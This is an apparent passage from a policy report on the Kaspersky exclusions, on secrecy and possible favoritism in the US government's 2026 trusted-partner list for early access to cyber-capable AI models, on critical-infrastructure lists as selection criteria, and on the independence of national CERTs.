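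In a 2024 lobbying entry, *Konkretisierung der Rolle des BSI sowie der Warnbefugnis des BSI*, Kaspersky also proposed limiting the BSI's warnings to flaws that a patch can fix. A patch cannot change which government a manufacturer must obey, so this limit would prevent the BSI from issuing another warning like the one about Kaspersky.

### What Kaspersky opened to inspection

Kaspersky has consistently denied working with the Russian government and has tried to let outsiders check its denials. Through its Global Transparency Initiative, it moved the processing of many customers' threat data to Switzerland and opened transparency centers where governments and business customers can examine its source code. Michels cited an outside audit that covered the development and release of Kaspersky's antivirus databases from August 2024 to July 2025 and found them protected against tampering, and a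 study for the Tyrol chamber of commerce in which the company met or beat the industry standard on 57 of 60 criteria.

This is more openness than many security vendors offer, and it makes a hidden back door in the reviewed code less likely. But the governments mainly feared a future order from the FSB. A source code review cannot protect against that, because the company could later change the code or withhold an update. Perhaps Kaspersky could have met the objection by moving its ownership, engineers and update systems out of Russia, though that would have fundamentally changed the company.

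No government has published a case in which Kaspersky knowingly helped Russia attack a customer. The most damaging reports came in 2017, when news outlets wrote that Russian hackers had used the software to steal classified material from an NSA contractor's computer (Mayer Brown, *BIS issues first ICTS ban prohibiting sales and updates to Kaspersky products*). None of the official decisions relied on that theft in its published reasons. Kaspersky says no incident since 2022 has confirmed the BSI's fears. That is some evidence in the company's favor, but a state with access through its software might well save it for a crisis.

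### Telling a security exclusion from a political one

Officials who exclude a firm nearly always cite security, so citing it doesn't prove that security was the reason. The Kaspersky cases suggest four questions that outsiders can ask to assess an exclusion.

1. Is the reason a legal or technical exposure? Russian law and kernel access are facts about Kaspersky's position, whatever anyone thinks of its founder. A restriction that covers only the products with the exposure is more believable than one that covers everything.
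2. Would the reason apply to any firm in the same position? If it would, the government should be able to write it as a rule.
3. Did the firm get notice of the reasons and a chance to answer while the answer could still matter?
4. Can someone other than the decider review the decision and reverse it?

| Measure | Exposure | Any firm so placed? | Chance to answer | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 17-01, 2017 | Yes, plus alleged personal ties | One company named | After issue, before removals | Same department; courts did not reach the merits |
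| Section 1634, 2017 | Yes, but covers all products | One company named | None in the statute | Court, on punishment only |
| Commerce ban, 2024 | Yes, with informational products exempt | One company, under a general rule | Three months, before the final decision | No appeal described in the decision |
| BSI warning, 2022 | Yes, heightened by war | One manufacturer named | Under two weeks at most | Courts, in urgent proceedings only |

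The Commerce ban does best on fairness and section 1634 does worst. The court upheld section 1634 because it found that Congress had not punished Kaspersky without trial, which the Constitution forbids. That standard is much easier to meet than fairness to an applicant.

All four measures are weakest on the second question because each named a single company. Romania came closer to a general rule in 2022, when it barred public bodies from buying antivirus products from any company originating in Russia or controlled by it. Such a rule is harder to use against one disfavored firm, but it can also exclude organizations that pose no danger. The same problem arises with FIRST's suspension of its Russian and Belarusian members.

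Even when every answer is good, the decision is still political, because someone has to decide that Russia is an adversary, and allied governments may disagree about other countries. The US government can also give American companies orders, as Anthropic's foreign users learned in June 2026, so another state could apply the same reasoning to those companies. Publishing a list of adversary countries at least lets voters and applicants see the political choice.

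If Judge Lin was right, the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic fails the test's first and third questions, but the appeals court accepted the security reasons for it. The test can't settle a dispute like that, though it identifies what the two sides have to argue about.

The Commerce timetable would be useless for an access list, because nearly three years is far longer than any head start. The 2017 directive is a better model. A decider could withhold access from a suspect firm at once, send it the reasons, allow a few weeks for a reply, and have an official who took no part in the first decision answer in writing. A wrongly excluded firm would lose some weeks of access, which is a much smaller harm than losing a national market. The decider should probably send the reasons privately, since Kaspersky lost most of its German business because of a warning that didn't ban any sales.

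Secret evidence is the hardest problem. An agency may know that a foreign service has an agent inside an applicant but be unable to tell the applicant without revealing its source. The firm then can't answer the real charge, so the fourth question has to count for more. A judge or inspector general with a security clearance could read the file and check that it contains evidence of an exposure, and that the agency has treated other firms the same way on similar evidence.

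## Favoritism and conflicts of interest in the government's list

Nobody has shown that the Trump administration put a company on its 2026 list of trusted partners as a favor, or kept one off out of spite. Outsiders can't rule out either, because officials have withheld the names, the reasons and the rules. Public discussion relies on some official documents, press reports based on unnamed sources, and a good deal of suspicion.

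The table grades the main claims. "Documented" means a court, an official document or a named person has put the claim on record. "Reported" means it rests on unnamed sources. "Conjecture" means nobody has produced evidence for it, though it may be true.

| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| Officials cleared the organizations that could get early access | Documented |
| Companies were scrambling for trusted-partner status | Reported |
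| A company won or lost a place through lobbying | Conjecture |
| Amazon's chief executive raised concerns about Anthropic's models before the June 12 order | Reported |
| Amazon did so to hurt a rival | Conjecture |
| The government retaliated against Anthropic in another dispute | Documented, as a judge's finding |
| Officials treated Anthropic's partners worse because of that dispute | Conjecture |

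### What officials have withheld

The best evidence about how the list works comes from a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested records from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act in August 2026 and sued them on September 1. On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce the key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

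The government did supply an index of the records it was withholding. It lists 30 records totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a summary on a little-known site. Twenty-eight are messages sent to AI developers between June 25 and September 17 that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. All are emails except one letter from the Commerce Department, presumably the June 26 letter that contained Annex A. The government says it withheld these messages because it derived the partners from confidential customer lists the developers had submitted.

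It is largely settled that the government approved partners rather than merely learning their names, since developers submitted customers and officials cleared them. Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele* reported that a White House official told CNBC in July that the administration did not approve model releases and that companies decided their timing and scale. That can be true even if officials were deciding which customers got a model early.

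The framework meant to govern this process is dated July 31, so officials had been clearing partners for five weeks before it was finished. Because it is only seven pages long and also has to cover model testing and the government's own access, it probably doesn't contain detailed criteria for hospitals and banks.

Customer lists are also a poor way to find neglected defenders. A regional hospital that had never dealt with Anthropic or OpenAI would not appear on one unless a developer added it. Officials who choose from such lists inherit the developers' commercial preferences, even if they treat every listed organization fairly.

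### The scramble for trusted-partner status

In September The Information called membership in the trusted partner program possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", although outsiders did not understand how companies got in. Membership could help a bank fix flaws before attackers found them, and a security company could use it to tell customers that the government trusted it.

According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a company's competitors don't know what it has learned from early access, and its clients can't tell whether it has access at all. The nonprofit warned that the secrecy left the public unable to rule out "undue influence, favoritism, or other concerning criteria", but it did not claim to have found any.

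Lobbying can be legitimate. When Nasscom reportedly asked Anthropic to consider Indian companies, it may have given Anthropic new information, and a trade body could do the same in Washington for rural hospitals. But a company with a Washington office can find out which official sends the clearances and what evidence persuades that official, while a rural hospital has no published address to write to. No public report has identified a company that got onto the list through this kind of access.

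According to Semafor, officials had a security objection to one partner, a South Korean telecommunications company, because they were worried about links to China. The public doesn't know whether officials told the company about their concern or gave it a chance to answer, so the test drawn from the Kaspersky bans can't be applied.

### Amazon and the June 12 order

Amazon, one of Project Glasswing's first partners, has invested in Anthropic, sells Anthropic's models through its cloud, and makes competing models of its own. It therefore stood to gain or lose in several ways when the Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

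A single unnamed source told Reuters that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, was among the technology leaders who raised security concerns about the models with senior officials that week (*Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, The Straits Times). The Wall Street Journal's *Amazon CEO Sparked Government Crackdown on Anthropic AI Models*, as summarized by Park (2026), reported that Amazon's security team had researched the models, and that Jassy's conversation with the White House and a research paper from Amazon seemed to have sped up the order. Semafor also attributed the shutdown to warnings from "Amazon and other companies".

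Amazon did not confirm any of this. According to Insider.gr's *Amazon*, an Amazon spokesperson said that governments often ask large cloud providers about possible security risks and that the company doesn't share the details. It is unclear from this reply whether officials approached Amazon or Amazon approached them. The difference matters because a company that brings a complaint itself has more to explain about its motives than one that answers an official's question as an expert.

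The administration blamed Anthropic. David Sacks, a White House adviser who used to run its AI policy, wrote that officials acted reluctantly after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Anthropic had written a day earlier that the bypass exposed only minor weaknesses, which other public models could also find. The Commerce Department later told Congress that it had relied on risk assessments by its own AI testing center. If so, Amazon may have prompted the inquiry without determining its result.

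Rivalry is a weak explanation for Amazon's conduct. The shutdown stopped Amazon from selling two of Anthropic's most powerful models, and it threatened the value of Amazon's investment in Anthropic, which had already filed confidentially to go public. A security team that finds a way around a model's safeguards also has good reason to tell someone. But the public learned of Amazon's part only through leaks, which don't show what officials knew about its interests. A written warning on file that declared those interests would have protected both Amazon and Anthropic.

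It would also help to know whether Amazon appeared in Annex A two weeks later. There would be good reason to include it, since many organizations run on its cloud. But if it did appear, a company whose warning contributed to the shutdown was among the first to get the model back, and its competitors would reasonably want to see the criteria.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Officials were also judging the customers of Anthropic, a company their government was fighting in court. In July 2025, Anthropic was one of four companies that received Defense Department contracts worth up to $200 million each. During later negotiations, it asked that its models not be used for mass surveillance of Americans, which it considered a violation of fundamental rights, or in fully autonomous weapons, because it thought the models were too unreliable.

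According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, President Trump told federal agencies on February 27, 2026, to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk. By May 1 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems, but not from Anthropic.

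The August and September court rulings concerned different designations, so they could reach opposite results. Judge Lin, who found retaliation, permanently blocked one designation on constitutional and procedural grounds. The appeals court upheld the other, which still lets the Pentagon remove Anthropic's products from its systems. The rulings suggest that the government may decline to use a supplier it considers risky but may not punish the supplier for its opinions. Neither case was about who could join Project Glasswing.

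The hostility began before the contract dispute. In 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Jones 2025, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*). In June 2026 he publicly defended the order that took Anthropic's models offline.

Even so, the list itself shows little sign of revenge. On June 26 Lutnick cleared more than 100 institutions for Mythos 5, while OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with the administration, released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 partners. Reuters noted that relations between Anthropic and parts of the government had been improving when the June 12 order arrived, which makes a coordinated campaign less likely. Commerce and the National Cyber Director handled the clearances, and the Pentagon had no publicly known role in them.

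However, impartiality requires more than a lack of proven bias. A judge being sued by one of the parties would normally hand the case to another judge. The administration could have asked an official uninvolved in the dispute to review any decision to refuse an Anthropic customer, but nothing public suggests that it did.

The dispute may also have affected the list without any official refusing anyone. Harris and Cho found that the government's actions had made contractors cautious about Anthropic. A company that depends on Pentagon business might have decided not to apply for Mythos, and an outsider looking at the list couldn't tell it apart from a company that wasn't interested. Some contractors were undeterred, including Booz Allen, which advertised its use of the model.

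### When the government has money at stake

The government can also have a financial interest in decisions about access. Under a deal that Jones described in December 2025, Nvidia could resume selling its H20 chip to China while sharing 15 percent of the revenue with the US government, so the government earned money from sales it had the power to forbid.

A federal stake in an AI developer would bring the same problem to access lists. Officials could raise the value of the government's shares by clearing customers for that developer, or lower it by steering them to a competitor. Even if officials ignored this, a rejected applicant would have no reason to believe they had. Someone who didn't answer to the officials managing the investment would need to vet that developer's customers, and probably its competitors' customers too.

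### How capture works without bad faith

Regulatory capture happens when a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Bribery can cause it, but other causes are more common. A large company has a lot at stake in a rule and can pay people to follow it full time, while each member of the public has too little at stake to do the same. Officials also depend on the industry for technical knowledge, and some will later want to work there. Over time, they hear the industry's view so often that it begins to seem like common sense.

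Suppose a developer sends an official a list of 300 customers and she has three days to clear 100. She recognizes the large banks and cloud companies, and a colleague has worked with several of them. She has never heard of a water utility in Ohio, so she sets it aside until someone can check it. The organizations she clears are mostly those that were already well connected, even though nobody has lobbied her or done her a favor.

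If her criteria were public, the utility could point out that it met them, and a researcher could notice that she had cleared few utilities. Because they are secret, neither can do so, and the only outsiders who can suggest improvements are the companies that have seen the rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, but no hospital or consumer group is known to have done so.

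On September 9, 28 organizations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked Trump to publish the framework. They warned that sharing it only with the largest AI companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. The signatories, which disagree about how much to regulate AI, included conservative-leaning groups such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, and the consumer group Public Citizen. Their letter was mostly about public accountability and trust, but they also argued that secrecy put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. According to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026), the administration had generally left such companies out of its discussions. Defenders that can't see the rules face a similar disadvantage.

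*White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, in Semafor, quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute calling the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Thierer expects the administration's secret process to burden companies arbitrarily, while the coalition warns in its letter of the more usual worry about capture, that the process could favor the largest companies. Both can happen, because a large company can survive a burden that would put a small competitor out of business.

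### The administration's reasons for secrecy

In August officials were planning a public event to promote the framework they had decided not to publish. They did not answer Semafor's question about their reasons. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that congressional Democrats were still asking for answers in October.

The lawsuit finally forced the government to give legal grounds for withholding the partner messages. It cited confidential business information, national security, and a 2015 law that protects companies sharing cyber-threat information. The first ground is reasonable, since OpenAI would not want Anthropic to have its customer list, and a utility might not want criminals to know that it is searching its network for security flaws. The third looks weaker, since a list of customers is not obviously information about a threat.

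In claiming the national security exemption, the government wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage". It covers only properly classified records, but the White House official who declined to "broadcast" the framework in August had implied that it was unclassified. The official may have been speaking imprecisely, or the government may have classified the document later. A judge can read the records privately to find out, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by November 6.

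The coalition accepted that the government might need to withhold parts of the framework for security or confidentiality. As a compromise, the government could publish the criteria now, report every few months how many organizations it cleared and refused in each sector, and release the names once a model is on general release.

### Records that would settle the matter

Several records would turn most of the conjecture in the table into fact, one way or the other:

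- **The framework's rules for choosing partners, with any criteria officials used before July 31.** Without these, nobody can say whether a decision was unusual.
- **The 28 messages, including Annex A.** They would show which organizations the government cleared, and when.
- **The customer lists that developers submitted.** Comparing them with the messages would reveal whom officials refused or delayed, and whether Anthropic's customers did worse than OpenAI's.
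- **Officials' reasons for each refusal.** A reviewer could check whether they had treated similar organizations alike.
- **A log of meetings and letters from companies seeking trusted-partner status.** If companies that lobbied got in more often than comparable companies that didn't, the suspicion of favoritism would have some support.
- **Amazon's research paper, the testing center's risk assessments, and any disclosure of interests Amazon made.** These would show how much the June 12 order depended on Amazon's word.

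Some of these records contain trade secrets or security details, so an inspector general or a judge might have to read them and publish only the findings. Protect Democracy's lawsuit would not produce all of them even if it succeeded, because in September the nonprofit narrowed its request to the framework, the terms of the Gold Eagle program, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the government's legal authority. The list of partners would not show which organizations asked for access and were refused.

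## Using critical-infrastructure laws as a ready-made list

Officials could avoid some of that suspicion by using lists they drew up before AI models could find flaws this well. Several laws and executive orders already identify organizations whose failure would badly hurt the public, such as banks, hospitals and power companies. Whoever decides on early access could offer it to those organizations instead of making a new list. Officials wrote the criteria for other purposes, so they can't have shaped them to suit a donor or one developer's customers.

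These lists are awkward to use in practice because the ones short enough to be useful are confidential, and outsiders can check only lists that cover hundreds of thousands of organizations.

### Laws that cover almost everyone

The US government defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. It sorts them into 16 sectors: chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; the defense industry; emergency services; energy; financial services; food and agriculture; government facilities; healthcare and public health; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste; transportation; and water and wastewater.

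The sectors date from a 2013 presidential directive. National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22) kept them in April 2024 and made CISA the national coordinator for critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024). President Trump ordered a review of the memorandum in March 2025, but a CISA official was still using the coordinator title in November 2026.

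Critical-infrastructure sectors have no register of members, so organizations cannot apply to join a sector or appeal being left out. Membership also does little to distinguish one organization from another, since most companies operate in at least one sector, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) comes closer to naming organizations. Covered organizations will have to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026), the rule CISA proposed in 2024 would cover any organization in the 16 sectors that is too big to count as a small business, plus certain categories, such as hospitals and communications providers, regardless of size. CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000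 organizations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

Each organization has to work out for itself whether the rule covers it. That can be difficult because, as Mondaq's *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules* points out, some sector definitions include anyone "involved with" a function while others include only owners and operators. Many of the descriptions come from 2015 planning documents that were not written for regulation.

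The rule is not yet in force. CISA sent the final version to the White House for review on October 1, and it was still there on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule's coverage may change, because CISA asked this year whether it should alter or drop the size test.

Industry has mostly pressed CISA for lighter duties and clearer definitions. If coverage also brought early access to AI models, some companies would start arguing that they should be covered. That might be a fair trade, since they would have to tell the government when they were attacked.

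### Short lists that outsiders can't read

The confidential "section 9" list is named after a section of Executive Order 13636, *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (White House, 2013). The order required the Secretary of Homeland Security to use "consistent, objective criteria" to identify infrastructure where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects, and to update the list every year.

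The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) developed the criteria with other agencies, regulators, trade associations and operators. It treated "catastrophic" as a higher standard than the "debilitating" one that defines critical infrastructure in general, according to DHS's *Notice of Completion of Notification of Cyber-Dependent Infrastructure* (2014). It then told the listed operators privately, and operators that heard nothing could conclude they weren't on the list. The notice doesn't give the number of listed operators. Those on the list can ask for faster security clearances and may get priority for technical help. Early access to a cyber model would fit easily with those benefits.

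The list also came with a better appeal procedure than any AI developer offers. Once a year, any operator could ask DHS to reconsider whether it belonged on the list. It could request a meeting, and DHS promised a written answer with reasons. But exchanging documents could take up to 120 days, and DHS set no deadline for its decision after that. An access program with a lead of 6 to 12 months would need a much faster procedure.

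DHS was still updating the list in 2018, when its *Support to Critical Infrastructure at Greatest Risk (“Section 9 Report”) Summary* (2018) recommended a program office to support the listed organizations. NSM-22 has since required CISA to identify "systemically important entities", whose disruption would cause nationally significant and cascading harm. This mandate builds on a requirement of the 2013 order, and the new list will also stay private, according to the law firm Wiley's *New White House Policy Previews Increased Cybersecurity Oversight and Regulation*. CISA builds the list from risk plans submitted by the federal agency responsible for each sector. CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* reports that the work has begun, but CISA doesn't appear to have published a way to contest a place on the list.

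CISA had started mapping such organizations before the memorandum, but only Congress could attach "benefits and burdens" to that status, as PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* reported. A developer could still choose to use the list when granting early access. Section 9 doesn't forbid a listed company from showing its notice to Anthropic or OpenAI, and CISA could answer yes or no when a developer asked about an applicant. Giving developers the whole list would be unwise, because an attacker who obtained it would learn which targets matter most.

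### Europe's two directives

The European Union has a broad law and a selective one. The broad one, NIS2, is a 2022 cybersecurity directive that covers 18 sectors and generally applies to organizations with at least 50 staff or more than about €10 million in turnover. It covers some kinds of organization, including public telecom networks, at any size. Each member state had to list its covered organizations by April 2025 and must review the list at least every two years. States tell the European Commission how many organizations are on their lists but don't have to publish the names.

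The Critical Entities Resilience (CER) directive, adopted alongside NIS2, covers 11 sectors and addresses physical threats, such as sabotage and floods, as well as other disruption. Governments choose organizations individually, based on whether each provides an essential service, has critical infrastructure in the country, and would cause significant disruption if it failed. They had until July 17, 2026 to choose, and must notify each organization within a month. NIS2 also applies to every organization chosen this way, regardless of size.

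Both directives work through national laws, and many states missed the October 2024 deadline for passing them. Germany's NIS2 law took effect only in December 2025. An organization that disputes its status must rely on the remedies in its own country's law, so similar hospitals in neighboring countries may have different chances of success.

### Six applicants, six lists

The table checks six applicants against each list. For the European columns, the first five are assumed to be based in the EU. The sixth, a South Korean company, runs no network in Europe or the United States. Two of the American lists are confidential, so their entries are guesses based on the published criteria.

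| Applicant | 16 US sectors | Section 9 list | NSM-22 list | CIRCIA proposal | NIS2 | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural hospital | Yes | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes | Yes, unless very small | If its government picks it |
| Large bank | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Cloud provider | Yes | Unclear | Probably | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Security start-up with 12 staff | Arguably | No | No | Depends on its product | Unlikely | No |
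| Two-person open-source project | No clear place | No | No | Unclear | No | No |
| South Korean telecom operator | No | No | No | Unclear | No | No |

The large bank qualifies almost everywhere, though it probably needs help least. The hospital qualifies under the broad laws but would probably be left off the American lists that are short enough to use for allocating scarce places. It might have a better chance in Europe, where a government can list a small hospital because it is the only provider in its area.

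The cloud provider clearly belongs to a critical-infrastructure sector. Montgomery (2026), a retired admiral, counted data centers in the communications and information technology sectors in testimony to a House subcommittee. The provider's place on the section 9 list is doubtful because the 2013 order forbids the Secretary to list "any commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services". That wording might exclude a cloud service but not the data centers behind it.

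Most of these lists are based on how much harm an organization's failure would do, so the start-up's skills don't help it qualify. An organization that finds flaws in other people's software can be very useful to defenders even if its closure would do little harm.

The Korean operator fails because each law protects its own territory. It is still unclear whether CIRCIA could apply to companies or infrastructure outside the United States, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026). A French operator would be on the NIS2 list but still count as foreign under the American ones. An American developer that used only American lists would therefore shut out most of the world without deciding to.

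### The operators on the list and the makers who are not

The main fault in using critical-infrastructure lists to choose cyber defenders is that they can leave out the companies able to fix vulnerable software. The lists were made to keep services running, so they name the organizations that run those services. NSM-22's list, for example, covers organizations that own, operate or control critical infrastructure, according to Crowell & Moring's *Changes to Critical Infrastructure Requirements*. Suppose a model finds a flaw in patient-records software that 900 hospitals use. All 900 belong to a critical sector, but none can repair the code. The company that wrote it can, but it may have 60 employees and run no hospital.

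The CIRCIA proposal is a partial exception. One of its information technology categories would cover companies of any size that sell, license or maintain software with certain sensitive functions, such as privileged access to a computer. It would include many makers of security products and might include the start-up in the table. But CISA wrote that category to collect incident reports, and the final rule could change it.

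European law has a similar gap. NIS2 covers cloud companies and firms that manage security for others, but a company does not fall under it just because it writes widely used software. Software makers have duties under a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which regulates products and does not rank their makers by importance.

Operators still have to install patches for them to work, and only a hospital can fix its own weak passwords or take its exposed servers off the internet. A list of operators is therefore a reasonable guide to who should receive fixes and help, but not to who should search for flaws in shared software.

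A natural remedy is to add vendors, and the US government once planned a way to collect their names. An order that President Biden signed four days before leaving office (White House, 2025) directed officials to recommend contract terms requiring software suppliers to send CISA statements about their security practices and a list of their federal customers. This would have given CISA a list of suppliers and a rough picture of which agencies depended on them. President Trump dropped the plan in June 2025.

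A decider could build something similar by asking each listed operator to name the ten suppliers whose failure would hurt it most, then counting how often each supplier appeared. Like Glasswing's test of 100 million people, this would measure a vendor by who depends on it, but the evidence would come from customers instead of the developer's own estimate. A small records company named by 900 hospitals would rank high whatever its revenue. The count would still miss components buried inside other products, including much open-source code, because hospitals often don't know they are running them.

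Incident reports could improve the count over time. Under CISA's proposal, a significant compromise through a third party would be one of four effects that trigger a report, so CISA would learn which suppliers attackers had used to get in.

Another remedy is to treat the lists as a minimum. Any organization on one would count as important enough for early access, and the decider could admit others for their skill. A hospital, for example, would not have to prove its importance. Someone would still have to check that each organization can keep intruders away from the model and has no foreign agents inside it, because being on a list doesn't establish either. CIRCIA's 316,000 organizations would also be too many for any program with limited places, so using them as the minimum would suit a basic tier, like Anthropic's, better than a model that only a few hundred organizations can use.

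The floor and the vendor count would work well together, because the floor covers organizations that must install fixes and the vendor count covers those that write them. Neither should limit who qualifies, because both would leave out independent researchers and two-person projects.

### Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities

Executive Order 14409 is meant to help the kind of organization that the short lists leave out. Section 2(c) directs CISA to ease access to covered models and other security tools, and gives "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" as examples of recipients. It gave the agency 30 days to release directives and guidance on easing this access, protecting civilian federal systems, and expanding programs that improve AI-enabled defensive tools.

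CISA's binding directives apply only to federal agencies. They can't oblige a developer to admit a hospital or fund the hospital's use of that access. The early results reflected that limit. The day after Trump signed the order, CISA's acting director promised AI platform access for the agency's federal partners by the end of the week, according to Federal News Network's *CISA close to issuing new cyber AI directive* (2026). A week later, CISA issued a directive on how quickly federal agencies must fix dangerous flaws, which it only encouraged private organizations to follow.

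CISA itself has been short of staff. In October, while rebuilding after staffing cuts, it published a strategy with a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). The White House has since said the agency had added more than 200 people and expected to add more than 400 others, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*.

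Even a hospital that gets early access might benefit little from the model. Someone has to point it at the right systems, judge whether its findings are real, and find a time to install each fix without interrupting care. Organizations already struggle to fix known flaws. Verizon figures quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* show that in 2025 organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of the vulnerabilities CISA lists as known to be under attack, down from 38 percent a year earlier, and that the median time to a full fix was 43 days. If a hospital with two IT staff is already behind, a model that finds 500 more flaws will mostly add to its backlog.

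Sorting the list may help more than lengthening it. When CISA applied its new criteria to one agency's flaws, only 1 percent needed fixing within three days, and more than 60 percent could wait for the next system update, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on 'highest risk' vulnerabilities* (2026). But Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalog of exploited flaws, doubted that more than a hundred agencies, most of which have far more staff than a rural hospital, could all meet a three-day deadline.

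Many community banks rent their main banking software from outside companies, so they can't change the code and may not have permission to test it. A local water utility may need to shut down equipment to update it.

The government has begun to offer these organizations help that doesn't require them to run a model themselves. Section 2(d) of the order created a clearinghouse to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate patch distribution. The administration launched it in July as Gold Eagle, and the White House (2026) promised that it would give public and private defenders "prioritized and actionable" information about threats and fixes. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals* that Project Lifeline 250, the pilot for South Carolina hospitals, connects vulnerable operators with support from industry, an approach officials had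 already used with Texas water systems.

The most useful way to carry out section 2(c) may therefore be to admit organizations that work on behalf of hospitals, banks and utilities. A security company serving 200 small hospitals could run the model, check the results, and send each hospital a short list of tasks for the week. If the hospitals had their own accounts instead, most of the accounts would probably sit unused. Anthropic's rules already allow this kind of service with separate approval.

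## National emergency response teams and their independence

Lists of important operators go out of date, but a national computer emergency response team (CERT) deals with many of those operators every week. It hears from a hospital when ransomware locks the patient records, and it often knows which company wrote the records software. The first CERT opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a self-copying program disabled a sizable part of the early internet. Well over 100 countries now have a national CERT.

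Much of a CERT's work is getting flaws repaired. A researcher who finds a hole in a router may not know whom to contact at the manufacturer, or may fear a lawsuit, so she tells the CERT. Its staff check that the flaw is real, find the manufacturer and any other company that uses the same code, and agree on a publication date with them. They keep the details secret until customers have a fix to install. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also helps national teams in Europe. Under its *Responsible disclosure policy*, it can assign CVE numbers to flaws that member states' teams discover or receive reports of.

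An organization with early access to a model like Mythos has to do much the same work as a national computer emergency response team (CERT), so a CERT should be a good judge of whether an applicant can manage it. A CERT could also confirm with a phone call that a hospital runs the network it wants to test. It has no model to sell, but its independence otherwise depends largely on where its government has placed it.

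### Where governments put them

| Team | Where it sits | What else its parent does |
|---|---|---|
| UK: National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Inside GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | Spies on and breaks into foreign systems |
| France: ANSSI | Under the prime minister's secretariat for defense and national security | Coordinates security policy; other agencies do the spying |
| Germany: BSI | Under the interior ministry | Oversees federal police, domestic intelligence and an office that builds surveillance tools |
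| Japan: JPCERT/CC | Independent nonprofit | No parent, but the economy ministry pays for much of its work |
| India: CERT-In | Under the electronics and IT ministry | Orders websites and posts blocked |
| China: CNCERT | Under the Cyberspace Administration | Controls online content |
| US: CISA | In the Department of Homeland Security | Enforces immigration law, protects the president, gathers some intelligence |

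A team's legal form reveals little about its independence. CNCERT has described itself as a nongovernmental nonprofit, much as JPCERT/CC does, yet it answers to China's internet regulator. Some countries divide the work among several teams. Poland has one national team for the military and another, inside its Internal Security Agency, for central government. The team that handles most other organizations, CERT Polska, belongs to NASK, a national research institute, as ServerNews' *В MikroTik RouterOS нашли шесть серьёзных уязвимостей* notes.

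### Why the spies next door matter

An agency that breaks into foreign networks needs security flaws that nobody has fixed. If a computer emergency response team (CERT) answers to the head of such an agency, the agency could use flaws reported to the CERT in confidence for its own attacks, and its head may have a reason to delay the fixes. People who suspect this will report later flaws to someone else.

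The best-known delay involved the NSA. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used a flaw in Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool built on it. Criminals or state hackers then put the tool into WannaCry, a worm that disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The NSA had found the flaw itself, so it betrayed no one's confidence, but the case still gives researchers a reason to be careful about which agency they report flaws to.

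Governments have accepted part of this argument in principle. In 2015, a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on voluntary norms for state behavior online. Under one of them, a state should not knowingly harm another state's authorized emergency response teams or use its own teams for malicious activity abroad. The norm resembles the rule that protects medics in war as long as they do not fight. Nobody enforces it, and it does not cover where governments house their teams. A team can also follow the norm and still tell colleagues in the same agency about a flaw.

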